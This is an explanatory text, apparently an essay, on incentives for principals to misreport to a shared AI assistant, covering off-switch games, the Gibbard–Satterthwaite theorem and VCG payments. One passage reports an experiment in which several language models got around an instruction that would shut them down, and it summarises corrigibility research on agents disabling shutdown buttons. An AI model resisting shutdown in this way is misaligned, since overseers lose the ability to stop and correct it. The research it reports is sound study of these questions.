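If Ben falsely puts *a* at −6, the total for *a* drops to −1 and *b* wins with 7. Ben now gets 5 instead of 3. If Anna also falsely puts *b* at −6, both plans total −1. Shutdown, at 0, now has the highest reported total, so the assistant switches itself off, although both Anna and Ben rank this outcome last.

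Ben didn't have to go that far. If Anna reported honestly, a report of 1 for *a* would have been enough, since *a* would then total 6 and lose to *b*. The table gives the outcome for each pair of reports, with Anna's true utility first and Ben's second.

| | Ben is honest | Ben puts *a* at 1 | Ben puts *a* at −6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna is honest | *a* (5, 3) | *b* (2, 5) | *b* (2, 5) |
| Anna puts *b* at −6 | *a* (5, 3) | *a* (5, 3) | Shutdown (0, 0) |

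Anna gains nothing by denouncing *b* if Ben is honest, because *a* wins anyway. She gains 3 if Ben tells the mild lie and loses 2 if he tells the extreme one. Ben should prefer the mild lie if Anna can only be honest or denounce *b*. But she might exaggerate how much she likes *a* by reporting 10. Ben's mild lie would then leave *a* ahead by 11 to 7, whereas his extreme lie of −6 would bring *a* down to 4 and let *b* win. Each of them lies more extremely because they expect the other to lie, and the assistant shuts down when both guess wrong.

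The situation resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does. The match is imperfect here because Anna gets her favourite plan even if nobody lies. Adding a compromise plan *c*, worth 4.5 to each person, would make it exact. If both are honest, *c* wins with a total of 9. If only one of them reports −6 for both rival plans, that person gets their favourite, worth 5. If both do so, the assistant shuts down.

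If Anna and Ben can only be honest or denounce both rivals, this version has an equilibrium in which Anna denounces with probability 1/7 and Ben with probability 1/5. The assistant then shuts down with probability 1/35, although neither of them wants it to. There are also two equilibria without randomness, in each of which one person denounces and the other is honest.

In the original example with two plans, either person can always outbid the other if reports have no limits. Anna can answer −6 with a huge positive number for *a*, Ben can answer that with a negative number of even greater size, and whoever reports last wins. If they report at the same time, no pair of fixed reports is stable, because the person whose favourite plan lost could always have named a bigger number.

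With limits of −10 and +10, both can go all the way. Anna then reports 10 for *a* and −10 for *b*, Ben reports the reverse, and both plans total 0, level with shutdown. The decision now depends on how the assistant breaks ties:

- If a tie means shutdown, both get 0, and each would have done better by giving way. The game of chicken continues. If Anna's extreme report is already on record, Ben can't make *b* win and does best to accept *a*, so it pays to commit first and in public.
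- If the assistant tosses a coin between the plans, Anna expects 3.5, while giving way would bring her 2. Ben expects 4, while giving way would bring him 3. Neither backs down, and the assistant ignores everything they said about the plans.

In this example, the coin toss gives an average total of 7.5, only slightly less than 8. Still, a cautious designer may not want an assistant to act at random when someone has objected to each plan as strongly as possible. Shutting down on a tie lets two people cause a shutdown that neither of them wants, even though it looks like the safe choice.

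A designer could also forbid negative reports. Then no plan could total less than 0, so Anna and Ben couldn't shut the assistant down by accident. But the light sleeper couldn't report that the robot is worse than nothing, and the robot would run every night.

### Statements, threats and presses

So far, Anna and Ben have only made statements about what they want. Ben could also threaten to use the switch, or press it, and these work differently.

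Ben might threaten to switch the assistant off if it starts on *a*. If the assistant believes him, *a* is worth 0 and *b* is worth 7, so it chooses *b* and Ben never has to switch it off. He is bluffing, because he would lose 3 by stopping *a*. But the threat can work even if the assistant isn't convinced. Suppose it correctly puts the totals at 8 for *a* and 7 for *b*, but thinks there is some chance *t* that Ben is stubborn enough to switch it off. Plan *a* is then worth 8(1 − *t*) on average, which is less than 7 when *t* exceeds 1/8.

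A press is harder to fake because it ends the off-switch game, so Ben would get 0 instead of 3 if he stopped *a*. A rational person therefore presses only if the plan is bad for them, though the plan may still be good for the group. If the light sleeper minded the robot only a little, at −1, they could honestly press the switch, and the household would lose a total of 4.

A false press helps the person who makes it only if the assistant acts again afterward. If the assistant takes the press as a rejection of *a* and restarts with *b*, Ben gets 5. He can also gain more slowly if the choice comes up every weekend and a single press teaches the assistant to switch to *b* from the next weekend on. Ben then loses 3 once and gains 2 each weekend after that, so he is ahead after two more weekends. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps but keeps a single human. In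 one version, shutdown is permanent and worth 0 from then on, so a person who falsely pressed the switch would give up everything the assistant could have done for them later.

The rules for restarting the assistant therefore matter as much as the off switch. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully specifies when the system may restart.

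Perez's simplest example of a stop is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone can press it without permission or even a reason, and a needless stop can injure riders. But people have little to gain from pressing it falsely, since they can't use it to send the escalator somewhere else. If a shared assistant responds to being stopped by offering another plan, a user could gain from a false stop by getting a plan they prefer.

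### Hiding a wish for shutdown

A principal can also hide that they want the assistant to stop. The light sleeper has no reason to do this, because with only two outcomes it would help the robot continue. When the assistant has several plans to choose from, hiding the wish can benefit someone who expects the assistant to continue anyway.

Suppose Cleo shares an assistant with a larger group. She would rather it shut down than carry out either of its plans, but she rates *a* at −1 and *b* at −10. The others' reports add up to 6 for *a* and 17 for *b*. If Cleo is honest, *a* totals 5 and *b* totals 7, so the assistant chooses *b*. She can't rate *b* any lower, since −10 is the limit, but she can report +4 for *a*, which raises its total to 10. The assistant then chooses *a*, and Cleo loses 1 instead of 10. The chosen plan's true total falls from 7 to 5, and the assistant has a false record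 that Cleo prefers *a* to shutdown.

Two people can mistakenly prevent a shutdown that they both want. Suppose the assistant's only principals are Cleo and someone with exactly the same tastes, and each wrongly believes that the other favours *b*. Both rate *a* at +4 as a precaution, so *a* wins with a total of 8 and the assistant carries it out. This is the reverse of Anna and Ben's case, where the assistant shut down although neither of them wanted it to.

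People may also keep quiet for reasons outside the model, such as fear of annoying a boss who likes the plan, or they may simply not act. Perez recounts that in February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The riders weren't misreporting anything, and they surely didn't want the escalator to keep running. But in the off-switch game, the assistant infers from an unpressed switch that its plan is good for the human. That inference is risky with real people, especially in a group, where each person may expect someone else to press the switch.

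### Evidence or command

The effect of a false shutdown request depends on whether the assistant treats pressing the off switch as evidence about its plan, as in the off-switch game, or as a command. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast a human pressing the switch with lightning tripping it. If the switch goes off with a fixed probability whether or not the plan is good, the assistant learns nothing from it and has no reason to wait for it. Frequent false presses also make a human's decision less useful as evidence.

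Take the earlier plan with a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −5, and let these now be totals for a group. Somebody presses the switch in every bad case, but one principal also presses in half of the good ones, for private reasons. Out of 100 such plans, there are 40 justified presses and 30 false ones. After a press, the plan is worth on average

(30 × 10 − 40 × 5) / 70 ≈ 1.4,

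which is more than the 0 from shutting down. If the assistant could still choose after the press, it would carry on. In the off-switch game it can't, but it can bypass the switch beforehand, and with presses like these it would do so. The break-even point is a false press in one good case out of three. Beyond that, honest presses lose their force too, because the assistant can't tell them apart from the false ones.

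Other researchers have designed assistants that obey a press of the off switch whatever it implies about the plan. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, splits the assistant's objective into five parts and gives deference the highest priority. The assistant scores +1 on this part for waiting for the human and −1 for acting directly or switching itself off. The parts are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for a failure to wait. Nayebi proves that such an assistant always waits if it can, even if the human's judgement is poor.

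*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) proposes another way to make an agent obey shutdown requests. In one example, an AI agent crosses a grid to reach a target. It must pass a square that may trigger a shutdown request, but a button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. Hudson first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so it has no reason to detour to the button. For each action, the agent then receives the reward it would have expected if it had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. Going straight to the target is still the best route, and accepting a shutdown on the way is now slightly better than refusing. The agent gets the same bonus for accepting any request that comes through a designated channel, whether or not the request is sincere.

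With assistants like these, a false request for shutdown always works. Ben's threat also becomes stronger, because the only remaining doubt is whether he would press. If the assistant obeys a press from any principal, each of them has a veto. This protects the light sleeper, who can always get a quiet night, but even honest vetoes can stop most of a shared assistant's plans. If each person independently dislikes one plan in five, the assistant carries out 80 per cent of its plans with one principal, 51 per cent with three and 11 per cent with ten.

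Nayebi proves that obedience is neither necessary nor sufficient for an assistant to do good on balance. To guarantee that the assistant's work is worth at least 0 on average, Nayebi adds two conditions. The human must stop the assistant whenever they expect its plan to be worse than stopping, and stopping must itself be worth at least 0 on average. Neither condition forbids stopping the assistant at other times, so someone who stopped every plan would satisfy the first, and the guarantee would hold even though the assistant never got anything done. The guarantee also assumes one human with one set of values, so it doesn't settle whose expectations count when Anna and Ben disagree.

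Restricting who may order a shutdown solves only part of the problem. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. A corrigible agent need not obey a stranger's order to shut down, but it would still defer to Ben, because he is a legitimate principal. According to the survey, deciding whose interests should come first is partly a governance choice, which no technical method can make alone.

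The two approaches can be combined. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replaces the shutdown button with the broader idea of a shutdown request and makes the duty to obey depend on the circumstances, because different situations may call for different behaviour. Thorstad is concerned with actions that would lead to an existential catastrophe, but a household assistant could similarly obey anyone at once in an emergency and weigh everyone's wishes the rest of the time. A principal who wants it stopped for another reason would then have to claim that there is an emergency.

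Such a claim might well work on a language model. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of cases. Researchers at DeepMind later found that this resistance disappeared in the three models they tested once they explained that a more capable system would take over. If an explanation makes a model more willing to stop, a principal can try inventing one. But other people can check a claim that the kitchen is on fire, unlike Ben's claim that he values plan *a* at −6.

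## What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

Adding up ratings, protecting whoever is worst off, counting Borda points and averaging demonstrations all rewarded somebody for lying. Of the rules tried so far, only a plain yes-or-no vote and an assistant that ignores everybody did not. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem explains this pattern. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently, with a different proof, in 1975.

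### The theorem

Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, gives a precise statement. Several people each rank the options, and a fixed rule with no element of chance turns the rankings into a single choice. Then at least one of the following is true:

- In some situation, somebody can gain by misreporting.
- One person, the dictator, always gets their favourite among the possible outcomes.
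- No more than two outcomes are possible.

If three or more outcomes are possible and people may have any preferences, every strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship. If a household assistant always books the restaurant the youngest daughter names, she is a dictator in this technical sense, whether or not she knows it.

The theorem's application depends on how many outcomes the rule can reach, not how many options are on the list, as Endriss (2019) notes in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*. If an assistant offers fifty restaurants but only two can ever win, the third case applies.

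Asking for ratings instead of rankings doesn't remove the incentive to misreport. Suppose the assistant picks the third of three plans when Ben rates them 10, 3 and 0, but picks the second when he rates them 10, 9 and 0 and everyone else's reports stay the same. Both reports rank the plans the same way, and anyone with that ranking prefers the second plan to the third. So if Ben's true ratings are 10, 3 and 0, he should report 10, 9 and 0. The same reasoning applies whenever two reports with the same ranking lead to different outcomes, so a strategyproof rule without chance has to ignore how strongly people feel, even though the sum of utilities depends on it.

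Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general result about *game forms*. A game form specifies the moves open to each player and the outcome of every combination of moves, but not the players' preferences (Miller 2007, *Power in Game Forms*). A move can be a ballot, a thumbs-up, a demonstration or a press of the off switch. Gibbard showed that, leaving chance aside, only trivial game forms ensure that every player, whatever their utilities, has a move that is best no matter what the others do.

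### Why a third option creates a dictator

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof about groups that always get their way. A small table can show the idea for two people and three options. Anna and Ben rank *a*, *b* and *c*, and the assistant follows a strategyproof rule that can choose any of the three.

If both people put the same option first, the assistant must choose it. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) also uses this preliminary result. Since *a* is possible, some pair of reports leads to it. Suppose Anna and then Ben replace their reports with ones that put *a* first. If either change moved the outcome away from *a*, the person who made it could get *a*, their favourite, by returning to the old report. A strategyproof rule doesn't allow such a gain, so the outcome stays at *a*.

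| Step | Anna's ranking | Ben's ranking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *a*, *c* | *a* |
| 2 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *b*, *c*, *a* | *a* |
| 3 | *b*, *a*, *c* | *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* |
| 4 | *b*, *c*, *a* | *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* |
| 5 | *b*, *c*, *a* | *c*, *a*, *b* | *b* |

In step 1 the outcome can't be *c*, because Anna could put *b* first, which would make it unanimous, and she prefers *b* to *c*. So it is *a* or *b*. Suppose it is *a*. (If it is *b*, the same argument makes Ben the dictator.)

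In step 2 Ben moves *a* to the bottom. The outcome can't become *b*, because then Ben would have gained in step 1 by making this change. It can't become *c*, for the same reason as before. So it stays at *a*, although Ben now ranks *a* last.

As long as Anna puts *a* first, she still gets it however she orders the other two options, since otherwise she would gain by reporting her old order. No other report from Ben can prevent *a*, since he would then gain by giving that report in step 2. Anna therefore gets *a* whenever she puts it first.

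The other three steps extend this power to *b*:

- In step 3 the outcome can't be *c*, because Anna could get *a* by putting it first and she prefers *a* to *c*. It can't be *a* either, because Ben could make *b* unanimous and he prefers *b* to *a*. That leaves *b*.
- In step 4 Anna swaps her last two options. The outcome is still *b*, her favourite, or she would swap them back.
- In step 5 Ben swaps his last two. If this produced *c*, he would have gained by doing it in step 4. If it produced *a*, Anna would be left with her last choice and could make *c* unanimous instead. So it is *b* again.

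Ben now ranks *b* last and can't prevent it from being chosen, so, as with *a* in step 2, Anna gets *b* whenever she puts it first. Repeating steps 3 to 5 with *b* and *c* exchanged shows the same for *c*.

With only two options, the argument does not go beyond step 2. Under the rule "stop unless both want to continue", either housemate can stop a cleaning robot, but neither can make it run alone. Each therefore has complete power over one outcome, but neither is a dictator.

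For larger groups, Ninjbat calls a set of people *decisive* if it always gets any option that all its members put first. The whole group is decisive, by the preliminary step. Ninjbat then proves that every decisive set of two or more people contains a smaller decisive set. Repeating this leaves a decisive set of one person.

### Rules that use chance

An assistant could also toss coins. Gibbard gives three examples of strategyproof rules that do, and calls them unattractive:

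- Put everyone's ballot in a hat, draw one, and choose the option at the top of it.
- Draw two options from a hat and hold a majority vote between them.
- Toss a coin to decide which of these two procedures to use.

He went on to prove that no strategyproof rule based on rankings is very different from these. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the result beyond rankings to every game form with finitely many players, moves and outcomes. If each player always has a move that is best whatever the others do, the rule amounts to a lottery over *unilateral* rules, in which only one player can influence the outcome, and *duple* rules, in which only two outcomes, fixed in advance, are possible.

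A unilateral rule can be more flexible than a dictatorship because it can let the one person choose between lotteries. For example, the assistant could offer Anna either plan *b* for certain or a coin toss between *a* and *c*. If she ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, her answer depends on whether *b* is worth more to her than the average of the other two. The outcome can therefore depend on how strongly Anna prefers one plan to another, but not on how strongly anyone else does.

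Most designers would also require that the assistant never choose a plan if everybody prefers some other plan to it. With three or more options, the 1977 paper shows that this leaves only lotteries over dictatorships, which draw a person at random and give them their favourite. The paper also describes a harmless exception, in which Ben breaks the tie if Anna likes two plans equally. This rule is neither unilateral nor duple and gives nobody a reason to lie, but Ben has a say only when Anna is indifferent.

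### Demonstrations as votes

Fickinger and colleagues apply the 1978 theorem to an assistant that learns from demonstrations. Suppose the robot gardener's hour consists of six ten-minute blocks, each spent on either the vegetables or the lawn. A person can then demonstrate 2⁶ = 64 different hours, or trajectories, and the robot can later carry out any of the same 64. Fickinger and colleagues treat these trajectories as both the ballots and the candidates. Each person votes by demonstrating a trajectory, and the robot's learning method uses the votes to select the trajectory it will carry out, perhaps with some randomness.

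The number of trajectories is finite as long as there are finitely many states, actions and steps, so the learning method is a game form of the kind Gibbard studied. However cleverly the robot infers what people want, the inference is just part of the rule. The only straightforward methods are therefore mixtures of two kinds: those that confine the robot to two trajectories, and those in which one person picks from a set of lotteries over trajectories. (The theorem leaves aside demonstrations that are best only for a razor-thin set of utilities.)

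But this argument has a gap. Gibbard's theorem assumes that people may value the outcomes in any way, while Fickinger and colleagues define a person's reward step by step and add it up, which excludes some ways of valuing a whole trajectory. If each person values each of the six blocks separately and the values add up, three people could settle every block by majority vote. Each would do best to demonstrate their true favourite for every block, any of the 64 hours could result, and nobody would be a dictator. So the impossibility doesn't apply to every case of demonstrations. It holds in full when a task is a single choice among three or more actions, because people can then rank the actions in any order.

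### At most one kth of the best welfare

Kleine Buening and colleagues use the theorem to work out what strategyproofness can cost. They prove that, with *k* people, any strategyproof method of learning from their comparisons achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible welfare in the worst case. Their proof uses the learning method to run an election:

1. Take an election with at least four options, and turn each option into an action with a feature of its own. A person's weights can then give the actions any values at all.
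2. Convert each voter's ranking into values. The first choice is worth 1, the second slightly less than 1, and the rest close to 0, in the right order.
3. Give these values to the learning method as reports, and declare the action it picks the winner.

If nobody can gain by misleading the learning method, nobody can gain by misreporting in this election either. So the election has a dictator or only two possible winners.

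Following one person and limiting the choice to two options can both lead to poor outcomes. Suppose ten colleagues let an assistant choose where they have lunch, and it always follows the first colleague. She values the steakhouse at 1 and the Thai restaurant at 0.99. The other nine value the Thai restaurant at 1 and the steakhouse at 0. The assistant picks the steakhouse, for a total of 1, though the Thai restaurant would have brought 9.99. If instead only two restaurants can ever win, all ten colleagues may value both at close to 0 and a third restaurant at 1. The total is then close to 0 out of a possible 10.

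A strategyproof method can therefore lose nine tenths of the possible welfare when *k* = 10. In the same example with *k* = 2, total welfare is 1 instead of 1.99, so a couple can lose about half. Collecting more feedback wouldn't help, because the example already assumes the assistant knows exactly what everybody reported.

Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example to extend the bound to rules that involve chance. Each person has a different favourite, but everyone has the same second choice. Drawing a person at random and choosing their favourite gives a total welfare of about 1, while the shared second choice would give almost *k*. This covers lotteries over dictators, but Gibbard's theorem also allows other unilateral rules. The assistant could draw a person and toss a coin between their top two options. This rule is also strategyproof, and in the example it chooses the shared option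 half the time, so it achieves at least half of the best possible welfare.

A bigger example restores the bound. Ten people each have 100 options that they value at almost exactly 1. Only one of these options is common to all ten, and it sits at a random place in each person's ranking. A rule that uses only one person's ranking picks the shared option about one time in a hundred, so the expected total is roughly 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1, or 1.1 out of 10. A rule that fixes two options in advance does no better, since there are nearly a thousand to choose from.

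Randomness therefore helps only if there are few options. If nobody's values are negative, an assistant that ignores everyone's reports and picks one of *m* options at random achieves, on average, at least 1/*m* of the highest possible total value. With four options that is a quarter, however many users there are. *Who to Trust for Truthfully Maximizing Welfare?* (2015) proves that no strategyproof rule without payments can guarantee more when there are enough people and no limit on how strongly one of them may feel.

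The guarantee improves somewhat if everybody uses the same rating scale. According to *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (2019), earlier work found a strategyproof rule that guarantees a share of order *m*^(−3/4), where *m* is the number of options, and showed that rules based on rankings alone can't do better than order *m*^(−2/3). For 16 options, *m*^(−3/4) is an eighth instead of a sixteenth, ignoring a constant factor.

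### A vote on shutdown

The exception for two outcomes is the most useful one for an off switch. If the assistant can only continue or stop, a yes-or-no vote is strategyproof, as it was for the housemates with the cleaning robot. That holds whether continuing takes one yes, half the group or everybody, as long as the designer fixes the threshold in advance. If the assistant lowered the threshold whenever supporters said they felt strongly, they could again gain by exaggerating.

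The exception covers only the vote itself. If the assistant chose the plan on the basis of earlier reports, the process as a whole has more than two outcomes. Suppose three colleagues rate two plans, with shutdown worth 0 to each of them:

| | Plan *a* | Plan *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | 4 | 6 |
| Ella | 3 | −2 |
| Finn | −2 | −5 |
| Total | 5 | −1 |

The assistant proposes the plan with the higher reported total and then holds a majority vote on whether to carry it out or shut down. If everyone reports honestly, it proposes *a*, Dev and Ella vote for it, and Finn gets −2.

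Finn does better by rating *b*, the plan he likes least, at +5. The reported total for *b* rises to 9, so the assistant proposes it. Ella and Finn then reject it in the vote, and the assistant shuts down. Finn gains 2 and the group loses a total of 5. Everybody voted honestly, but Finn had lied earlier, in his ratings, when the three outcomes *a*, *b* and shutdown were all still possible.

A vote on shutdown is therefore fully exempt from the theorem only if the plan comes from somewhere else, such as a fixed timetable, and the result doesn't affect what the assistant proposes next. Even then, a majority can outvote someone like the light sleeper.

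### Other ways out

Relaxing any of the theorem's other conditions can also avoid its conclusion. One condition is that people may have any preferences, but housemates choosing a temperature usually each have a favourite and like other temperatures less the further they are from it. Such preferences are called *single-peaked*, and the proof above fails for them. If *b* lies between *a* and *c*, nobody ranks it last, so Ben can't have the ranking that step 5 requires. The assistant can then choose the median of the favourites, which is strategyproof.

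Fickinger and colleagues doubt that this helps much with demonstrations, because the rewards in real tasks often have several peaks. Someone choosing a holiday, for example, may love the sea and the mountains but not want to stay halfway between them.

A decision that consists of separate questions can also restrict people's preferences, as with the six blocks of gardening. Wojtowicz and colleagues study a model that chooses between two answers to each of many queries, where a person's total welfare is the sum of their welfare from each query. They prove that voting on each query separately is strategyproof, provided that an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely to be chosen. Both this paper and the one by Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that values are linear in an option's features. The result doesn't contradict the 1/*k* bound, because Kleine Buening and colleagues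 give every action its own feature, so people can rank the actions in any order.

Money works by restricting preferences in another way. When an outcome includes both a plan and a bill, people no longer rank outcomes in every possible order, because everyone prefers a smaller bill for the same plan. VCG payments, which charge people for the loss their reports cause others, rely on this.

The theorem also assumes that people care about what the assistant does but not about the report itself. That is reasonable for a rating, which takes no effort to give, but less so for a demonstration, because a gardener who spends an hour on the wrong bed is left with the result. So in their first paper, Fickinger and colleagues state the impossibility only for cases where the demonstration matters little compared with what the robot does later.

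Finally, a designer can accept a weaker guarantee than strategyproofness, such as that honesty is best on average if the others are honest. The design then no longer protects against people who guess wrongly about each other.

### What doesn't follow

The theorem doesn't imply that people will lie. Gibbard calls a rule manipulable if someone could gain by misreporting in even one logically possible situation. To take advantage of such a situation, a person has to notice it, have some idea of what the others are reporting and be willing to lie. The textbook chapter *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* uses "manipulation" as a technical term for strategic misreporting, without implying that it is always undesirable.

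Such situations can also be fairly rare. Fickinger and colleagues consider three people who each name one of three options. The option with the most votes wins, and the assistant breaks ties at random. Each person's utilities add up to 1. Abandoning a favourite can help only if the other two people have each named a different one of the remaining options. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, worth 1/3 on average, while switching to the second choice makes that option win. Lying therefore helps only if a person's second choice is worth more than 1/3 to them, which is true in a third of all possible cases. If the other two vote at random, they split this way two times out of nine, so a given person can gain by lying in 2 cases out of 27, or about 7 per cent.

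Not every strategyproof rule fails badly in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe their factor of *k* as a worst case, and their example depends on one person disagreeing with everyone else. Gibbard thought any lottery over unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide, but how much damage such a lottery does depends on how much people disagree.

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much welfare is lost by a rule that follows a randomly drawn person, using real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the answers of language models. In theory, this rule can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, for example when a few people care intensely about something that a large majority mildly opposes. On these four datasets, it lost only a limited share. In the kidney and food data, people differed much more in how strongly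 they felt than in what they wanted, so a decision that suited one person usually suited the others.

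## Payments that remove the gain from misreporting, and their limits

If the assistant can also bill its principals, each of them cares about both what the assistant does and what they pay, and the assistant can set the bills so that nobody gains by misreporting. The standard bill of this kind is the VCG payment, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. It charges each principal for the loss their report causes the others.

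Vickrey's auction is the simplest example. The highest bidder wins the painting but pays only the second-highest bid, which is what the runner-up loses by not getting it. A shared assistant can work out the same kind of charge in three steps:

1. It finds the outcome with the highest total reported value.
2. For each principal, it sets that person's report aside and finds the outcome that would be best for the others.
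3. It charges the person the difference between what the others would get in step 2 and what they get in step 1, both according to the others' own reports.

To see why honesty is then best whatever the others report, let vᵢ(x) be the value in money that principal *i* truly places on outcome *x*, and rᵢ(x) the value they report. The assistant chooses the outcome x* with the highest reported total. Principal *i* pays

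pᵢ = H₋ᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*),

where H₋ᵢ is the highest total that the others' reports could reach without *i*. After paying, principal *i* has

vᵢ(x*) − pᵢ = [vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ rⱼ(x*)] − H₋ᵢ.

H₋ᵢ depends only on the others' reports, so principal *i* can't influence it and wants the assistant to make the bracket as large as possible. The assistant maximises rᵢ(x) plus the same sum of the others' reports. If *i* is honest, rᵢ equals vᵢ, so the assistant maximises the bracket. No false report can give *i* a better result, even if the others are lying.

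With a single principal, honesty was easy because the human and the assistant had the same payoff. The charge restores this for several principals by making each person's payoff equal to the total that the assistant maximises, apart from an amount that person can't influence.

### What it costs to stop the robot

Take the three housemates again, who value running the cleaning robot at −6, +2 and +3, and read these numbers as euros per night.

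| | Light sleeper | Second housemate | Third housemate | Decision | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All are honest | −6 | +2 | +3 | Stop | Light sleeper pays 5 |
| Second overstates | −6 | +10 | +3 | Continue | Second pays 3 |
| Second and third overstate | −6 | +10 | +10 | Continue | Nobody pays |

If everyone is honest, the robot doesn't run because of the light sleeper's report. Running it would have been worth 5 to the other two, so the light sleeper pays 5, which is still better than a loss of 6. If the second housemate claims +10, the robot runs, at a net loss of 3 to the other two. The second housemate then pays 3 for something worth 2 and would have done better to be honest.

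If the second and third housemates both claim +10, neither report changes the decision alone, because the other two reports still total +4 without it. The robot runs, nobody pays, and the light sleeper is left with −6.

The rule is still strategyproof, since that property covers only one liar at a time. Each colluder depends on the other to keep the deal, but neither would save anything by breaking it. Each only has to report more than 6, enough to outweigh the light sleeper without the other's help. If the scale allows it, the light sleeper could respond by reporting −15. The robot would still run, but each colluder would now pay 5. This is risky, because if the other two were honest and valued the robot at 12 in total, the light sleeper would stop it and pay 12 for a quiet night worth 6.

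Even without collusion, the rule charges people for justified shutdown requests. Stopping the robot is the right decision for the household, but the light sleeper who asked for it pays 5 euros and would have been better off if nobody had bought the robot. The charge depends on how much the others want the robot, not on how badly the light sleeper needs quiet, so a light sleeper who can spare only 4 euros has to let it run.

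Poverty also distorts honest reports, because the values are in money. Two people may suffer equally from the noise, but the poorer one will usually pay less to end it. If the light sleeper would pay at most 4 for a quiet night, the honest report is −4, the total is +1 and the robot runs.

A designer can shift this burden by replacing H₋ᵢ with another amount that *i* can't influence, such as 0, and the proof still works. With 0, each person receives the others' reported total for the chosen outcome, or pays it if it is negative. When the robot stops, nobody pays anything. But if the light sleeper's value were −4, the robot would run, the light sleeper would receive 5, and the other two would pay 1 and 2. Somebody outside the household would have to supply the missing 2. Even a person who didn't mind the noise would receive 5, so everyone would want to count as a principal.

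### Billing the groups that share a model

Sun and colleagues adapt the charge to their company that fine-tunes one model for several groups. In symbols, the company maximises

Σ wᵢvᵢ(θ) − D(θ),

where θ is the trained model, wᵢ is the size of group *i*, vᵢ(θ) is the average score that the group gives the model's answers, and D(θ) is the penalty for straying from the original model. Group *i* pays

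pᵢ = M₋ᵢ − [Σⱼ≠ᵢ wⱼvⱼ(θ*) − D(θ*)].

Here θ* is the model the company delivers, and M₋ᵢ is the highest value the bracket could have reached if the company had trained a model without group *i*. The company computes everything from the groups' reports.

Apart from the penalty, this is the VCG formula. With the plain VCG charge, a group's net benefit would follow the total score alone, and the group could gain by pushing the model further from the original than the company wants. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design* (2024) proposes a similar charge and mentions that the company can also handle this problem by treating the original model as one more participant with its own reward function.

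In the earlier example of the marketing and legal departments, the charge leaves marketing worse off if it lies. If marketing is honest, it pays 0.05 out of its expected score of 0.59 and keeps 0.54. If it lies about the cautious answer, its expected score rises to 0.87, but the charge rises to 0.47, so it keeps about 0.39.

Sun and colleagues also prove that the company has little choice about what to charge. For the usual penalties, any payment rule that makes honesty a dominant strategy equals their rule plus an amount that the group's own report can't affect. If the company also wants never to pay a group and never to leave an honest group with a negative result, it must always charge at least pᵢ, and in some situations it can't charge noticeably more.

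In practice the company only estimates how much a group likes a model, for instance by sampling answers. If the scores it uses are off by at most ε for any answer, a group of size *w* can gain at most 2*w*ε by misreporting its reward model. For a group of seven and an error of 0.02, the most it can gain is 0.28, compared with a highest possible value of 7. A group has no reason to look for a good lie if finding one would cost more than this.

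The amount M₋ᵢ is expensive to find, because the company has to train another model without each group. With ten groups, that means ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts:

- The company can pick the best of the intermediate versions it saved while training the main model. This needs no extra training, but a group's report affects which versions exist, so the guarantee of honesty is no longer strict.
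- It can train without each group but stop early. This keeps the guarantee, but the company may sometimes have to pay a group instead of charging it.

In other settings, the payments take less computation. In *Inference Auctions* (2026), users bid on how a system schedules their requests. The naive method reruns the scheduling once for each user, with that user left out, but the paper gives an algorithm that finds all the payments from a single stored tree of requests. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) applies a VCG-style charge when combining people's reported preferences, and simple optimisation methods can compute that charge. Sun and colleagues leave open how much any shortcut for fine-tuning must give up.

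Tests on Llama-2 7B used two groups with sizes of 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3. With the charge in place, no group did better by inflating its size or exaggerating its reward model than by reporting honestly in any of these cases.

Sun and colleagues also ran a test with three groups, simulated from published scores, that shows how large the charge can be. A group of three that reported its true size got a value of 2.66 and kept 0.57 after paying. When it claimed to be 50% larger, it got a value of 3.00 but kept only 0.50. The charge removed the gain from lying, but it also took nearly four fifths of the value the group got from the model when it reported honestly.

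Llama-2 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related charge with Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the test involved AI agents reporting their confidence rather than people reporting their preferences. Each of six agents stated how likely its own contribution was to be useful, and a platform selected two of them based on these reports.

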